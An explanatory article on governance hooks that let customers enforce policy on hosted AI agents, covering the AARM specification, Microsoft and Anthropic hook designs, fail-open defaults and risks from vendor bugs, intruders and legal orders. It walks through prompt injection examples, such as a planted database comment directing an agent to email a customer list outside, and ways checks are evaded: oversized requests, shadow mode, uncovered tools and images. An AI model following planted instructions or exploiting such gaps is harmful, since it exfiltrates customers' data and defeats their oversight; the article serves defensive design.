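# AI deployments in which the vendor's own enforcement hooks are not trusted

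## Hosted agents and the checks that vendors run for customers

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as looking up a record or sending an email. Companies can run agents on their own machines, but many use hosted agents, which run on the servers of the company that supplies them (the vendor). ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Microsoft Copilot are examples of hosted agents. The customer does not control a hosted agent's code, the machines it runs on, or the network between those machines.

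Customers still want their own rules to bind the agent, and some vendors support this. The customer sets up a policy service, which the vendor's software queries for permission before the agent acts. This works only if the software makes the query every time and follows the answer. Many customers may find it reasonable to rely on the vendor for that, but those who cannot accept it need another way to constrain the agent.

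### One request and who handles it

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they take effect. It starts from an ordinary request, in which a user asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team.

The model produces only text, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to act on another system, and it specifies the tool, the operation and the parameters. The software around the model, called the agent runtime, assembles the model's input, extracts tool calls from its output, carries them out, and returns the results to the model as new input. For the sales report, this loop runs at least twice, first to query the database and then to email the summary that the model writes from the figures. Both calls use credentials that the user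 has delegated, so the database and the mail system receive what look like normal requests from a legitimate account.

When the agent is hosted, control over these parts divides roughly as follows.

| Part | What it does in the sales request | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User and user's account | Sets the task and lends the credentials | Customer |
| Model | Chooses the query, writes the summary, picks the recipients | Vendor |
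| Agent runtime | Assembles input, carries out tool calls, returns results | Vendor |
| Servers and internal network | Run the model and the runtime | Vendor |
| Sales database and mail system | Return the figures and deliver the email | Customer, or another supplier under the customer's account |

The customer controls where the user's sentence enters and the database where the query arrives, but everything in between happens on the vendor's side. Some hosted agents also come with the vendor's own tools, such as web search or code execution, and a call to one of these may never reach a system that the customer owns.

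### Why the model cannot police itself

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The material can be a web page, an email or hidden text in a PDF, and the user may never see it.

Suppose a comment field in the sales database contains an instruction for the assistant to send the full customer list to an outside address for "backup". The user's account may read customer records and send email, so a permission check allows both steps, even though together they are a breach. Permitted steps can also lead to a breach without an attacker. Errico describes an agent that a user asks to help prepare for a client meeting. It reads the client's emails, finds a mention of competitor pricing, searches for competitor data, and ends up in confidential strategy documents, with a plausible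 reason for each step.

Errico concludes that the model and the software that steers it "cannot be trusted as a security boundary". The attack research behind that conclusion dates largely from 2023 and 2024, and success rates against current models may well differ. But a customer that needs a rule to hold every time cannot rely on a model that even occasionally follows planted instructions to enforce it. The check has to run after the model chooses an action and before the action takes effect.

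### Hooks, decisions and enforcement

A governance hook is a point in the agent runtime where the vendor's code consults a policy service before going on. When the model asks to email the sales report, the runtime stops at the hook before sending it and passes a description of the action to the customer's policy service: the tool, the operation, the recipients and text, the user the agent is working for, and as much of the session's history as the vendor shares. The policy service checks this against the customer's rules and returns an answer. One of Errico's sample rules refuses any email to an address outside the company once the session has accessed personal data. That rule allows the email of the report to the leadership team but blocks one sending the customer list to a stranger.

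In this exchange, the policy service is the decision point, which decides whether an action is allowed. The enforcement point, which stops the action or lets it through, is part of the vendor's runtime. If the policy service refuses the email, the refusal takes effect only when the runtime blocks the email.

What a hook can prevent also depends on when it runs. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, which helps operate cloud services, listed two hook events. The first occurs when the agent is about to give its final response, and the second occurs after a tool has finished running. At the second, the customer's hook can withhold the tool's result from the agent, but it cannot recall an email that the tool has already sent. Other products offer a hook that runs before the action. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes one in GitHub Copilot's coding agent, in public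 preview.

Even a well-timed hook can check only the actions that reach it. Coverage is the share of the ways the agent can act that pass through the enforcement point. If the runtime consults the policy service about the email tool but not the code-execution tool, an agent blocked from emailing a customer list can still run a short script that posts it to a website.

If the policy service crashes or takes too long to reply, the runtime must either let the waiting email go out (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Failing open lets staff keep working through an outage, but it also lets anyone who can take down the policy service disable the rules. Errico's core requirements forbid failing open.

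A system's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that no customer list leaves by email without approval, the base includes the customer's policy service and its rules, the vendor's hook, any other part of the runtime that could reach the mail system by another route, the operating systems underneath, and whatever process the vendor uses to change any of these. The model is not part of the base, because a working hook blocks the unapproved email even if an attacker completely fools the model. This is the main benefit of a hook, and a customer gets all of it from a vendor that is honest and careful.

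### An older standard for enforcement points

Computer security settled on a standard for enforcement points long before there were AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set it out for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a malicious user who was authorized to use the machine and could write programs for it. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

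Any mechanism that puts this idea into practice must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. A check that someone can alter protects nothing. Anderson observed that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must itself be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. The mechanism must be small because the system's security depends entirely on it, and there is no basis for certifying the system without a way to establish that the mechanism works in every case.

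Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but it did not apply that limit to most of the operating system code that ran on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

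An agent runtime has roughly the same role as an operating system. It acts for the user, has wide powers, and contains the check. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) states that the check must apply to all programs, "including the operating system itself". For a hosted agent, the hook would therefore have to apply to the vendor's own code as well as the model's requests.

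Anderson also warned that where the manufacturer maintains the software, nobody can guarantee that it contains no "trap door", a hidden way around the controls. The panel proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having cleared staff write them in a secure environment. The customer of a hosted agent cannot do this and, unlike the Air Force, does not operate the computers either. A vendor's hook may meet all three of Anderson's conditions, but the customer cannot check this directly because the vendor owns the code and the machines.

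### AARM and its four architectures

AARM is a specification intended to describe what a modern enforcement system for agents should do. Herman Errico published the paper that defines it in February 2026. The paper lists Errico as an independent researcher. Errico writes in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (2026) that the name came out of product research at Vanta, a company that sells compliance software. Vanta gave the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit body that publishes security standards. The Alliance announced the gift on 29 April 2026 in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), and Errico stayed on to lead the technical work.

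In late November 2026, the page of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* described the group as still developing the specification, and members could help shape the threat model and conformance requirements, among other things. The alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft open for public comment until July, assigns runtime enforcement to AARM within the alliance's larger framework for governing agents.

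In April, Errico counted 42 security companies building in this area, three of which (Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal) had passed an independent conformance check. Companies that sell policy engines have an obvious interest in a standard under which agent vendors open hooks for them. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is an argument about design. The paper reports no measurements of a working system and leaves the loss of speed and capacity for later study.

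Errico describes four architectures, which differ mainly in where enforcement happens. A protocol gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tools that checks each tool call before forwarding it. SDK instrumentation places the check in the agent's own code, wrapped around the functions that call tools. A kernel monitor watches the agent's requests to the operating system and blocks forbidden ones. Vendor integration relies on a governance hook inside the vendor's runtime that gets its decisions from the customer's policy service.

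A customer needs control of the network to install a gateway, of the code to instrument it, and of the host to monitor its kernel. With a hosted agent, the customer controls none of these, so only vendor integration is left. (The project's README, *AARM*, lists only the other three architectures.) Errico requires, among other things, that the vendor's hook run before the action and hold the action until an answer arrives, but the vendor has to meet these requirements.

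### Who decides and who enforces

Vendor integration separates policy decisions from their enforcement, which the other architectures keep together. Errico writes, "Policy logic and decisions are customer-controlled. Enforcement mechanism is vendor-controlled." Even if the customer writes excellent rules, runs the policy service on its own hardware and decides every request correctly, it has no control over an action that the vendor's code never submits for a decision.

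Relying on the vendor in this way fits poorly with AARM's general threat model, which treats the model and the software that steers it as untrusted, but trusts the components that intercept actions and the operating system, network and hardware beneath them. In a gateway that the customer runs, the two groups are easy to separate because the untrusted agent and the trusted proxy are on opposite sides of a network connection. In a hosted agent, the vendor supplies both, so the boundary is somewhere inside the vendor's own software, and the customer has to rely on the vendor to say where. Errico acknowledges that this is a significant trust assumption that the other three architectures do not require.

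The paper accordingly lists situations in which a customer should not use vendor integration. Two are practical: the vendor offers no hooks, or the agent cannot wait for an outside service to reply. The remaining one is a matter of security, and it applies where "Trust in vendor implementation is not acceptable for your threat model". (A threat model is an account of the attackers and failures that a defence has to withstand.)

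Yet in the same paper's comparison, vendor integration is the only one of the four architectures that works for hosted agents, so a customer that heeds the warning is left with none of them. The closest alternative is a fallback that Errico suggests for customers whose vendor has no hooks, which is to apply the rules at the tools and interfaces that the customer owns. Errico calls this partial coverage, limited to the tools that the customer exposes to the agent. The warning is a single line, and Errico does not say which threat models it covers.

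## What the customer trusts when the vendor enforces its policy

A customer who trusts a vendor's hook relies on several separate claims about the vendor's software, any of which can be false while the rest hold. Errico's sample rule, for example, refuses email to outside addresses once the session has accessed personal data. The rule works only if the runtime submits every action that could send the data out, waits for the decision, follows it, and carries out an allowed action exactly as described. The runtime must also describe the session accurately and apply the customer's chosen default when no decision arrives. These conditions must still hold after the vendor's next update.

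Errico sets five requirements for vendors that offer hooks. Four of them bear on particular claims in this list.

| What the customer relies on | How it can be false | What AARM requires of the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Every path to action passes through the hook | The runtime submits calls to the email tool but not to the code-execution tool | A callback before each tool call |
| The check finishes before any effect | The runtime sends the email while it waits for the answer | A hook that holds the action until the decision arrives |
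| The runtime obeys the verdict | The runtime records a refusal and sends the email anyway | The ability to block, change, postpone or escalate the action |
| The action executed is the action shown | The policy service approves one recipient and the runtime adds another | Nothing explicit |
| The context is true and complete | The runtime leaves out an earlier query that returned personal data | At least the tool, operation, parameters, user and session |
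| Silence has the result that the customer chose | A late answer counts as approval although the customer chose blocking | Failing closed as an available option |
| Updates leave all of this intact | The vendor adds a tool that skips the hook | Nothing |

Finally, customers must be able to obtain receipts, the signed records of each action and decision. Receipts may help a customer discover later that one of the claims was false, but they do not ensure that the claims are true.

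AARM has a general rule that an allowed action proceeds unchanged, which would forbid the runtime from adding a recipient after approval. But Errico does not repeat the rule among the vendor's obligations, and no requirement in the paper covers updates. So a vendor could meet all five requirements on the day of an assessment and stop meeting them after an update a week later.

### AARM's conflicting rules on failing open

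The paper is also inconsistent about what should happen when the policy service gives no answer. Its core requirements prohibit any fail-open mode, but its vendor requirements call for failing closed only "as a configurable option". A product could meet the vendor requirements and still fail open unless an administrator changes a setting.

The two requirements don't quite fit together, even if the vendor requirement is read as covering what the vendor must offer and the core requirement as covering how the customer must set it. The core requirement forbids having a fail-open mode, not just using it, and a vendor that lets each customer choose has one. Errico is equally lenient about SDK instrumentation, recommending but not requiring that it fail closed. The most sensible reading is probably that a hook with both modes is acceptable if the customer selects blocking, and that a hook that can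 only fail open is unacceptable.

### Two documented hooks

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building custom agents, which run on Microsoft's servers. Its external threat detection feature is a governance hook. According to Microsoft, before each tool call the agent sends a description of the call to an outside web service, which decides whether to allow it. The customer can build this service, buy it from a security company, or use Microsoft Defender. A customer that picks Defender relies on Microsoft to make the decision as well as enforce it.

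Microsoft's guide for developers of such services includes a sample request in which a user has asked the agent to email a customer. The agent has looked up the customer's address and proposes to send the email, but the proposed call also contains an attacker's address in the blind-copy field. The policy service receives all the parameters, detects the blind copy, and replies that the agent should not send the email. A user who read only the agent's messages would probably never have noticed the extra address.

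Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers hooks on inference (running a model on an input) to organisations on its Claude Enterprise plan. It announced them in beta in August 2026 in the post *Inference hooks*. One configuration covers the Claude chat application, the Claude Code programming agent, the Cowork agent and several other products. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* reported that Anthropic's earlier inline checks were limited to hooks in Claude Code on the user's own machine.

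Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, an overview page in the documentation, describes the exchange. Anthropic's servers send the conversation to the customer's policy service, which Anthropic calls an "AI security server", and hold the request until a verdict arrives or the time limit passes. If the verdict is a refusal, the user sees a message with the policy service's reason.

Both hooks accept only two answers, allow and deny. AARM calls for three more: changing the action's parameters, pausing it for human approval, and deferring it until more information is available. This limits the rules a customer can write. A company might want a manager to approve any email with more than a hundred recipients, but neither hook can hold the email while the manager reads it. The policy service has to deny the email, and someone has to arrange the approval another way and then ask the agent to try again.

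OpenAI and Google do not appear to document a comparable hook for ChatGPT or Gemini that lets the customer's own service refuse a tool call before it runs. Some large customers may have private arrangements. Everyone else has only the fallback that Errico suggests, which is to enforce the policy at the customer's own tools.

### Checking before the action or after it

Copilot Studio's hook runs before the tool does, early enough to stop an email. Inference hooks initially ran only before each run of the model. In September 2026 that was the single event listed in Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, the guide for developers of policy services. The transcript sent with each event included tool calls and their results, so the policy service could eventually check everything the agent had done, but only after each tool had finished. The Next Web also reported at launch that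 a tool's response was inspected before it reached the model.

In the sales example, such a policy service would have received the user's request, then the figures from the database, and finally the mail system's confirmation that it had sent the email. Refusing at that point would have kept Claude from reading the confirmation but would not have recalled the email.

The design makes sense for data loss prevention, which means keeping regulated or confidential data out of places where it should not go. Anthropic states that this is the most common use. A company that worries about card numbers reaching the model needs a check on what enters the model. The check also gives some protection against planted instructions, because the policy service would receive the planted comment in the sales database before Claude did and could block the request.

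To do so, however, the policy service must either recognise the comment as an attack or refuse every request that contains customer records. Errico's sample rule avoids this problem by letting the session read the records and refusing only the outside email that follows. A check on the model's input cannot enforce that rule, because the email appears in the input only after the mail system has sent it.

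By early December 2026, Anthropic had closed much of this gap. The current version of its *Develop an Inference hooks integration* describes a second event, which occurs when a response from Claude contains tool calls, before any of them runs. The event requires the "Validate tool calls" setting, which lets inference hooks stop an email before it is sent. Without that setting, the hooks still check only what enters the model.

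The policy service gives one verdict for all the tool calls in a response. If Claude proposes to look up a calendar entry and email a customer list in the same response, the service must allow both or refuse both, and a refusal ends the whole response. This is inconvenient but cautious. The event also covers tool calls made by code that Claude runs in its code-execution tool, which could otherwise be an easy way around the check.

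### Paths that the hooks leave out

Microsoft applies external threat detection only to agents that use generative orchestration, in which a language model chooses the tools. Copilot Studio skips the check for classic agents, which mostly follow conversation paths that their authors set in advance. A company that wants its rule about outside email to apply to every agent therefore has to find its classic agents and constrain them in some other way. Classic agents arguably need the check less, since an attacker has a harder time getting them to take an unplanned action, but an author can still build a bad path by mistake.

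Anthropic warns that the tool-call event may leave out some of the chat application's own tools. Most of these look harmless, such as the tool that gives Claude the user's local time, but some read the user's past chats and saved memory. The next check on the model's input includes the results of any omitted call, so the policy service can still stop Claude from using them. In voice conversations, a small share of tool calls never reaches the policy service, and Anthropic advises customers not to rely on the hooks as their only control there.

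Some features also run the model outside any conversation that the hooks govern. Code Review, for instance, examines proposed changes to a customer's software on GitHub, and Claude Security scans whole code repositories. The customer sees the results but not the transcripts, and the policy service receives nothing. The hooks also do not apply when organisations use Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. A company that uses Claude both through the chat application and in its own software would need a separate control for the software.

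The customer's own settings can also let requests through uninspected. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* describes a rollout percentage, the share of requests to be inspected, which is meant for use while a customer is introducing its policy service. At 95 percent, about one in twenty requests skips inspection, even if the customer has chosen to block requests when the policy service fails. Anthropic randomly selects requests separately for each turn of a conversation, so the policy service may inspect a user's first message and miss the second.

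Administrators can also exempt people by role, or limit inspection to chosen roles. Under the second option, requests with no staff member behind them go uninspected, including requests that use API keys and conversations with Claude in Slack. In shadow mode, the policy service receives requests and returns verdicts but the hook blocks nothing, so that a customer can test its rules on real traffic. These settings have legitimate uses, but they make the vendor's administration console, and everyone who can change the settings in it, part of the trusted computing base. An attacker who took over an owner's account could leave the policy service running and switch the hook to shadow mode.

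Hooks that check every tool call can still miss some effects, because a tool may do things that the call does not specify. Errico classes tools as only partially trusted because a system that checks calls cannot prevent malicious behaviour inside the tools themselves.

### What the policy service can see

A policy service can apply a rule only to facts it has. According to Microsoft, each request that Copilot Studio sends to the service contains the user's message, the definition of the proposed tool, the input values the agent has proposed for it, and identifiers for the agent and the conversation. It may also contain recent chat messages, recent tool outputs, the user's identity, and the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool.

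The items in the second group are optional, but two of them matter for the sample rule. If the query that returned personal data is no longer among the recent outputs, the policy service can't take it into account unless the service kept a record from an earlier request. AARM's minimum items include the user's identity, so a policy service that needs it should probably refuse any request without it.

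The agent's explanation for an action can help an investigator, but the model that wrote it may have been following planted instructions. If the policy service gives weight to a plausible explanation, the attacker can argue for the action, which defeats the purpose of putting the check outside the model.

Anthropic sends the whole conversation with every check on the model's input. According to Anthropic, the tool-call event contains only Claude's latest message, because an earlier event already included the rest. To enforce the sample rule through the tool-call hook, a customer therefore has to build a policy service that stores the earlier event and matches it to the tool call by a session identifier. This identifier is sometimes missing. For Claude Code, it comes from the program on the user's computer, and Anthropic describes it as a best-effort value. The customer also has to decide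 what the service should do when the match fails.

Tool names can also be misleading. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which anyone can run a tool server. Whoever defines a tool chooses its name, so a malicious server can offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one. Anthropic warns developers not to treat the name as a trust boundary. For some tools, it also sends the server's address, with a marker that is true only if Anthropic's own servers make the connection. The marker can be false for a connector in the chat application even when Anthropic connects to it directly. Requiring a verified address would therefore block some legitimate tools, but without that requirement the customer may rely on an address that nobody has confirmed.

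A more obvious gap is that the policy service cannot inspect images. Anthropic sends it the text that can be extracted from an attachment but never the file itself, so an image arrives as an attachment with no file name and no text. A screenshot of the customer list goes through unchecked, and so would instructions hidden in an image. A strict customer could refuse every attachment that arrives without text, but its staff could then not show Claude a screenshot.

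Beyond the limits that the vendors document, a faulty or dishonest runtime could leave out a message or alter a parameter, and the policy service would have no second copy to check against.

### Obeying the answer and doing what was shown

The vendors' documentation can only state what the runtime should do with a verdict. Microsoft states that the agent invokes or skips the tool according to the reply. Anthropic states that a refusal stops all tool calls in the response, even if the reason given is too long or the reference number is malformed.

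Anthropic requires even a refusal to carry the normal success status of the web protocol HTTP, with a readable verdict inside the response. A developer might reasonably have the policy service refuse a request with HTTP's standard "forbidden" status instead. Anthropic would treat this as a malfunction and, under the default settings, let the action go ahead. The policy service's own log would show a long series of refusals, with no sign that they had no effect.

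The customer also trusts the runtime to carry out the action that the policy service approved. That can fail if something changes between the check and the action, a problem security engineers call "time of check to time of use." For example, an agent might ask to attach a file called "Q3 summary" to an email, and the policy service might look up the file and find it harmless. If someone replaces the contents before the mail system reads them, the email that is sent differs from the one the policy service approved. This can happen even when the vendor is honest. A careless vendor could cause the same failure by letting another component rewrite the recipients after the check.

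Anthropic signs its requests with a secret that it shares with the customer, so that the policy service can detect forged or altered ones. The signature protects the description in each request while it travels between the two companies, but it doesn't ensure that the runtime acts as described.

### When no answer arrives

Both vendors let actions through by default when the policy service fails. In Copilot Studio the time limit is one second, and customers have no documented way to extend it. Anthropic allows five seconds unless the customer sets another limit, up to ten, and that limit covers the entire exchange, including connection setup. One second is enough to check a fixed rule about email addresses, but it may be tight for a policy service that judges whether an action fits the user's original request. Errico estimates that one such comparison could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds,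 not counting network delay.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a customer can prevent a late answer from counting as approval. The February 2026 version of the setup instructions describes a setting for when the policy service responds late or with an error. The default is to allow the agent to respond, and the alternative is "Block the query". But according to a note further down the same page, the agent uses the tool if no decision arrives within one second. The June version of the developer guide also states that the agent treats a late reply as permission, and it does not mention the option to block.

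The note and the guide most likely describe the default, and nobody updated them when the setting was added. But the text could also mean that the blocking option applies only to errors. A customer that depends on failing closed should test this by selecting "Block the query", making a test policy service wait two seconds before it answers, and asking an agent to do something harmless.

The choice between allowing and blocking an action when the policy service does not answer in time matters even if failures are rare. Suppose the service receives 20,000 checks a day and answers 99.5 percent of them in time, leaving 100 to the failure setting. If the setting is to allow, 100 actions a day, or about 36,500 a year, go ahead without a decision from the customer's policy service. If it is to block, staff get 100 refusals a day that are not based on any rule. To reduce the number to one a day,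 the service would have to answer 99.995 percent of checks in time.

The 100 unanswered checks are also unlikely to be a random sample, because long conversations take longer to send and examine, and some may not get through. Anthropic notes that its requests can reach about 10 megabytes in practice, while nginx, a widely used web server, accepts only 1 megabyte unless its operator raises the limit. If the policy service's web server rejects a request as too large, Anthropic counts a failure, and under the default setting the conversation continues without inspection. On a badly configured system, someone could therefore avoid the check by making the conversation long enough, perhaps by planting a very large document for the agent to read.

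After sustained failures, Anthropic stops contacting the policy service and applies the failure setting to every request that the hooks would otherwise inspect, a mechanism called a circuit breaker. Anthropic starts testing for recovery ten minutes later, though an administrator can restore enforcement sooner. If the 20,000 daily checks all fall within an eight-hour working day, about 417 arrive in ten minutes, so a single short outage could let through four times as many unchecked actions as a whole day of occasional timeouts.

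Blocking avoids this, but it is more disruptive the more the company relies on the agent. While the circuit breaker is open, nobody whose requests are subject to inspection can use Claude. Failures inside Anthropic's own systems, before the request reaches the customer, also count as failures. So a customer that fails closed has to keep its policy service extremely reliable and still accept occasional stoppages that it did not cause. That may be the right choice for an agent that can move money, but many companies would reasonably prefer to let an agent that summarises meeting notes keep running.

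### What an update can change

The addition of the tool-call event shows how much a hook can change within a few months. It strengthened the hook, but not every customer got the full change automatically. Anthropic turns tool-call validation on by default in new configurations, so an administrator who set up inference hooks earlier needs to check whether it is on. The change was also easy to miss, because the 5 November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* lists inference hooks among several new security controls for Enterprise customers without mentioning tool calls.

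The policy service may also need an update. Anthropic plans to add more types of event, and it tells developers to return "allow" for any type their software does not recognise, because an error would count as a failure, and enough failures would trip the circuit breaker and suspend the checks that do work. But when Anthropic adds a new kind of check, an older policy service that follows this advice will approve everything submitted for that check until the customer writes rules for the new event. Meanwhile, the exchange will look normal to both sides because the replies will be prompt and the verdicts valid.

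Microsoft similarly advises Copilot Studio developers to track the version number in each request, but not to have their software reject a request because the number is new. Microsoft considers all current versions compatible with one another. That assurance concerns the message format, so a customer could still receive correctly formatted requests from an agent that had just gained a tool the hook doesn't cover.

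## When relying on the vendor becomes unacceptable

Errico advises against vendor hooks where the customer's threat model rules out trust in the vendor's implementation. Applying that advice means asking what could stop the vendor's code from enforcing the customer's rules. The cause could be a bug, an outside intruder, a vendor employee, a legal order, or the vendor's own interests, which may turn against the customer in an open dispute. A correctly written hook helps with only some of these.

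### A bug that opened confidential email to Copilot

Bugs are the most ordinary cause. A well-documented one affected Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and other Office programs that answers questions using the user's emails and documents. Companies may not want it to use all of them, so Microsoft lets administrators put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on emails and files, and write a data loss prevention rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a given label.

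*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which such a rule worked. The author sent an email labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

In January 2026, the rule failed for two folders. A fault that Microsoft tracked as CW1226324 caused Copilot to summarise emails in Sent Items and Drafts, even if they had the label and the customer had set the rule correctly. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue". Other folders seem to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumed that Copilot could also read incoming messages that were part of a sent thread.

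Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued a service alert thirteen days later, on 3 February. The Stack, which saw Microsoft's log of alerts, reported that Microsoft had identified the faulty code and begun to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the issue. In the first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed the alert until the news site BleepingComputer covered the fault two weeks later. According to TechInformed, Microsoft was reporting by 20 February that the fix had reached most affected environments.

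The fault may be older than the first complaints. The Stack could not tell whether an update broke the rule on 21 January or customers just began to report the fault that day. The public incident records that TechInformed examined omit how many customers the fault affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

Microsoft said in its defence that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorized to see, a claim that *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) also reported. If so, Copilot did not show one employee's confidential mail to another, which limited the harm. But the rule was meant to keep the mail from Copilot, not from its author. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries inside them.

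Microsoft both makes and enforces the decision in a data loss prevention rule of this kind, so the rule is not quite a governance hook. It failed because Copilot could reach two folders where the rule did not take effect, and a hook can have the same kind of gap. A hook that sent every retrieved email and its label to the customer's policy service would have given the customer a chance to refuse. But the developers who overlooked the two folders once could have overlooked them again when adding a hook, which would then have done nothing.

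Attackers can also trigger bugs deliberately. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through specially written links. The security company Varonis discovered the flaw, and Microsoft patched it. The attack combined prompt injection with ordinary web security flaws, so a check on tool calls alone might have missed how the data left.

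### An intruder in the vendor's systems

An attacker who breaks into the vendor may not need the agent. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, links the group to the Chinese government. The group's victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

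Storm-0558 did this by forging login tokens. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is, and the mail system opens the mailbox to anyone who presents a valid one. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own tokens.

That key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the mail system's developers assumed a shared software library would check which accounts a key was valid for. The library did not, and the developers had not added the check themselves. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

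A hook in an agent would have made no difference, because the intruders read the mail directly through the web version of Outlook. A hook would have been more useful if they had used the forged logins to give an agent instructions. A rule against sending customer data outside the company would still have applied, though the policy service would have identified the intruders as the ambassador. Intruders who could change the agent runtime could have removed even a perfectly written hook.

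The Storm-0558 attackers are known to have stolen email, but not to have altered software. The Cyber Safety Review Board also noted that a different state-backed group reached Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems in a separate intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. That access is closer to what an attacker would need to tamper with an enforcement hook.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 intrusion and lacked security controls that other cloud providers had. In its reply to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*, Microsoft acknowledged that it needed a new culture of security engineering in its own networks. It added that no organisation is immune to a well-resourced attacker, which also applies to the customer's own systems.

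### An insider, or someone with an insider's account

A vendor employee who can deploy code or change settings could stop the hook from enforcing one customer's rules, alter an action after approval, or switch the hook off for an hour. The hook constrains only employees who have no more control over the agent than an ordinary user.

There seems to be no public case of a vendor's employee disabling a customer's hook. One of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses in the Storm-0558 investigation was that an insider stole the key during its creation, but this was not confirmed. Microsoft describes strict controls on staff who work on its production systems, including background checks, dedicated accounts and access limited to a particular task and time. Such controls reduce the number of people a customer has to trust, but the customer cannot choose or supervise them.

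A customer who considers malicious employees too unlikely to plan for should still consider the risk that an outsider compromises an employee's account. Microsoft's leading explanation for the stolen key is that operational errors let it leave the secure environment, and intruders then reached it through an engineer's compromised account. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected a more specific version of this explanation because it had not found the file that supposedly contained the key. If the explanation is right, the intruders had an honest employee's access, and a hook would have protected the customer no better than it would against a malicious employee.

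### A legal order

A court or government can require a vendor to do something that the customer would refuse. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee of inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) lists both as witnesses.

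Microsoft receives data through UGAP, which heise online's *Not sovereign* describes as the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public services. Senators asked Carniaux to guarantee that this data would never go to the US government without the agreement of the French authorities. Under oath, he answered, "No, I cannot guarantee" it (translation by All About Industries). ActuIA attributes this to the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad.

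The testimony was about what the law could require, and it concerned orders to hand over data. It did not concern orders to switch off a customer's controls or make an agent act. A customer who fears such an order is extrapolating, but the fear is not absurd, because a vendor that runs the agent would be technically able to comply.

A hook can't protect data from a legal demand made to the vendor, because it controls only what the agent does, and the vendor can copy stored conversations or files without involving the agent. If the customer ran the system itself, it could still be ordered to hand over data, but the order would normally have to go to the customer, who would at least know about it and could contest it.

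### The vendor's own interests

A vendor's interests can differ from the customer's even when the vendor is not hostile. The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion through a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs as standard at no extra charge. The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate account of the intrusion online. Microsoft acknowledged the error to the board in November 2023 but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions.

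Even without evidence of sabotage, a vendor that earns money from security features and loses reputation from failures has reasons to charge for a hook's coverage or to describe a gap in mild terms. A correctly written hook will still enforce the customer's rules on whatever reaches it, but the vendor decides how much does.

In a dispute, the vendor may also have a reason to act against the customer. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over the terms for military use of Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

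The department argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. It also argued that a company with its own red lines might disable or alter its model during an operation. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance on that scale would endanger basic rights. It denied that it could change or switch off a model in the department's systems. The department was concerned that Anthropic might interfere with a model, not that it had already sabotaged one.

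Anthropic's denial depended on where the model ran. The vendor of an ordinary hosted agent cannot make the same argument, because it operates the runtime and can change it at any time. A hook would not settle such a dispute anyway, because it can block actions the customer does not want but cannot make the vendor carry out a requested action or keep the service running.

### When the hook is the only barrier

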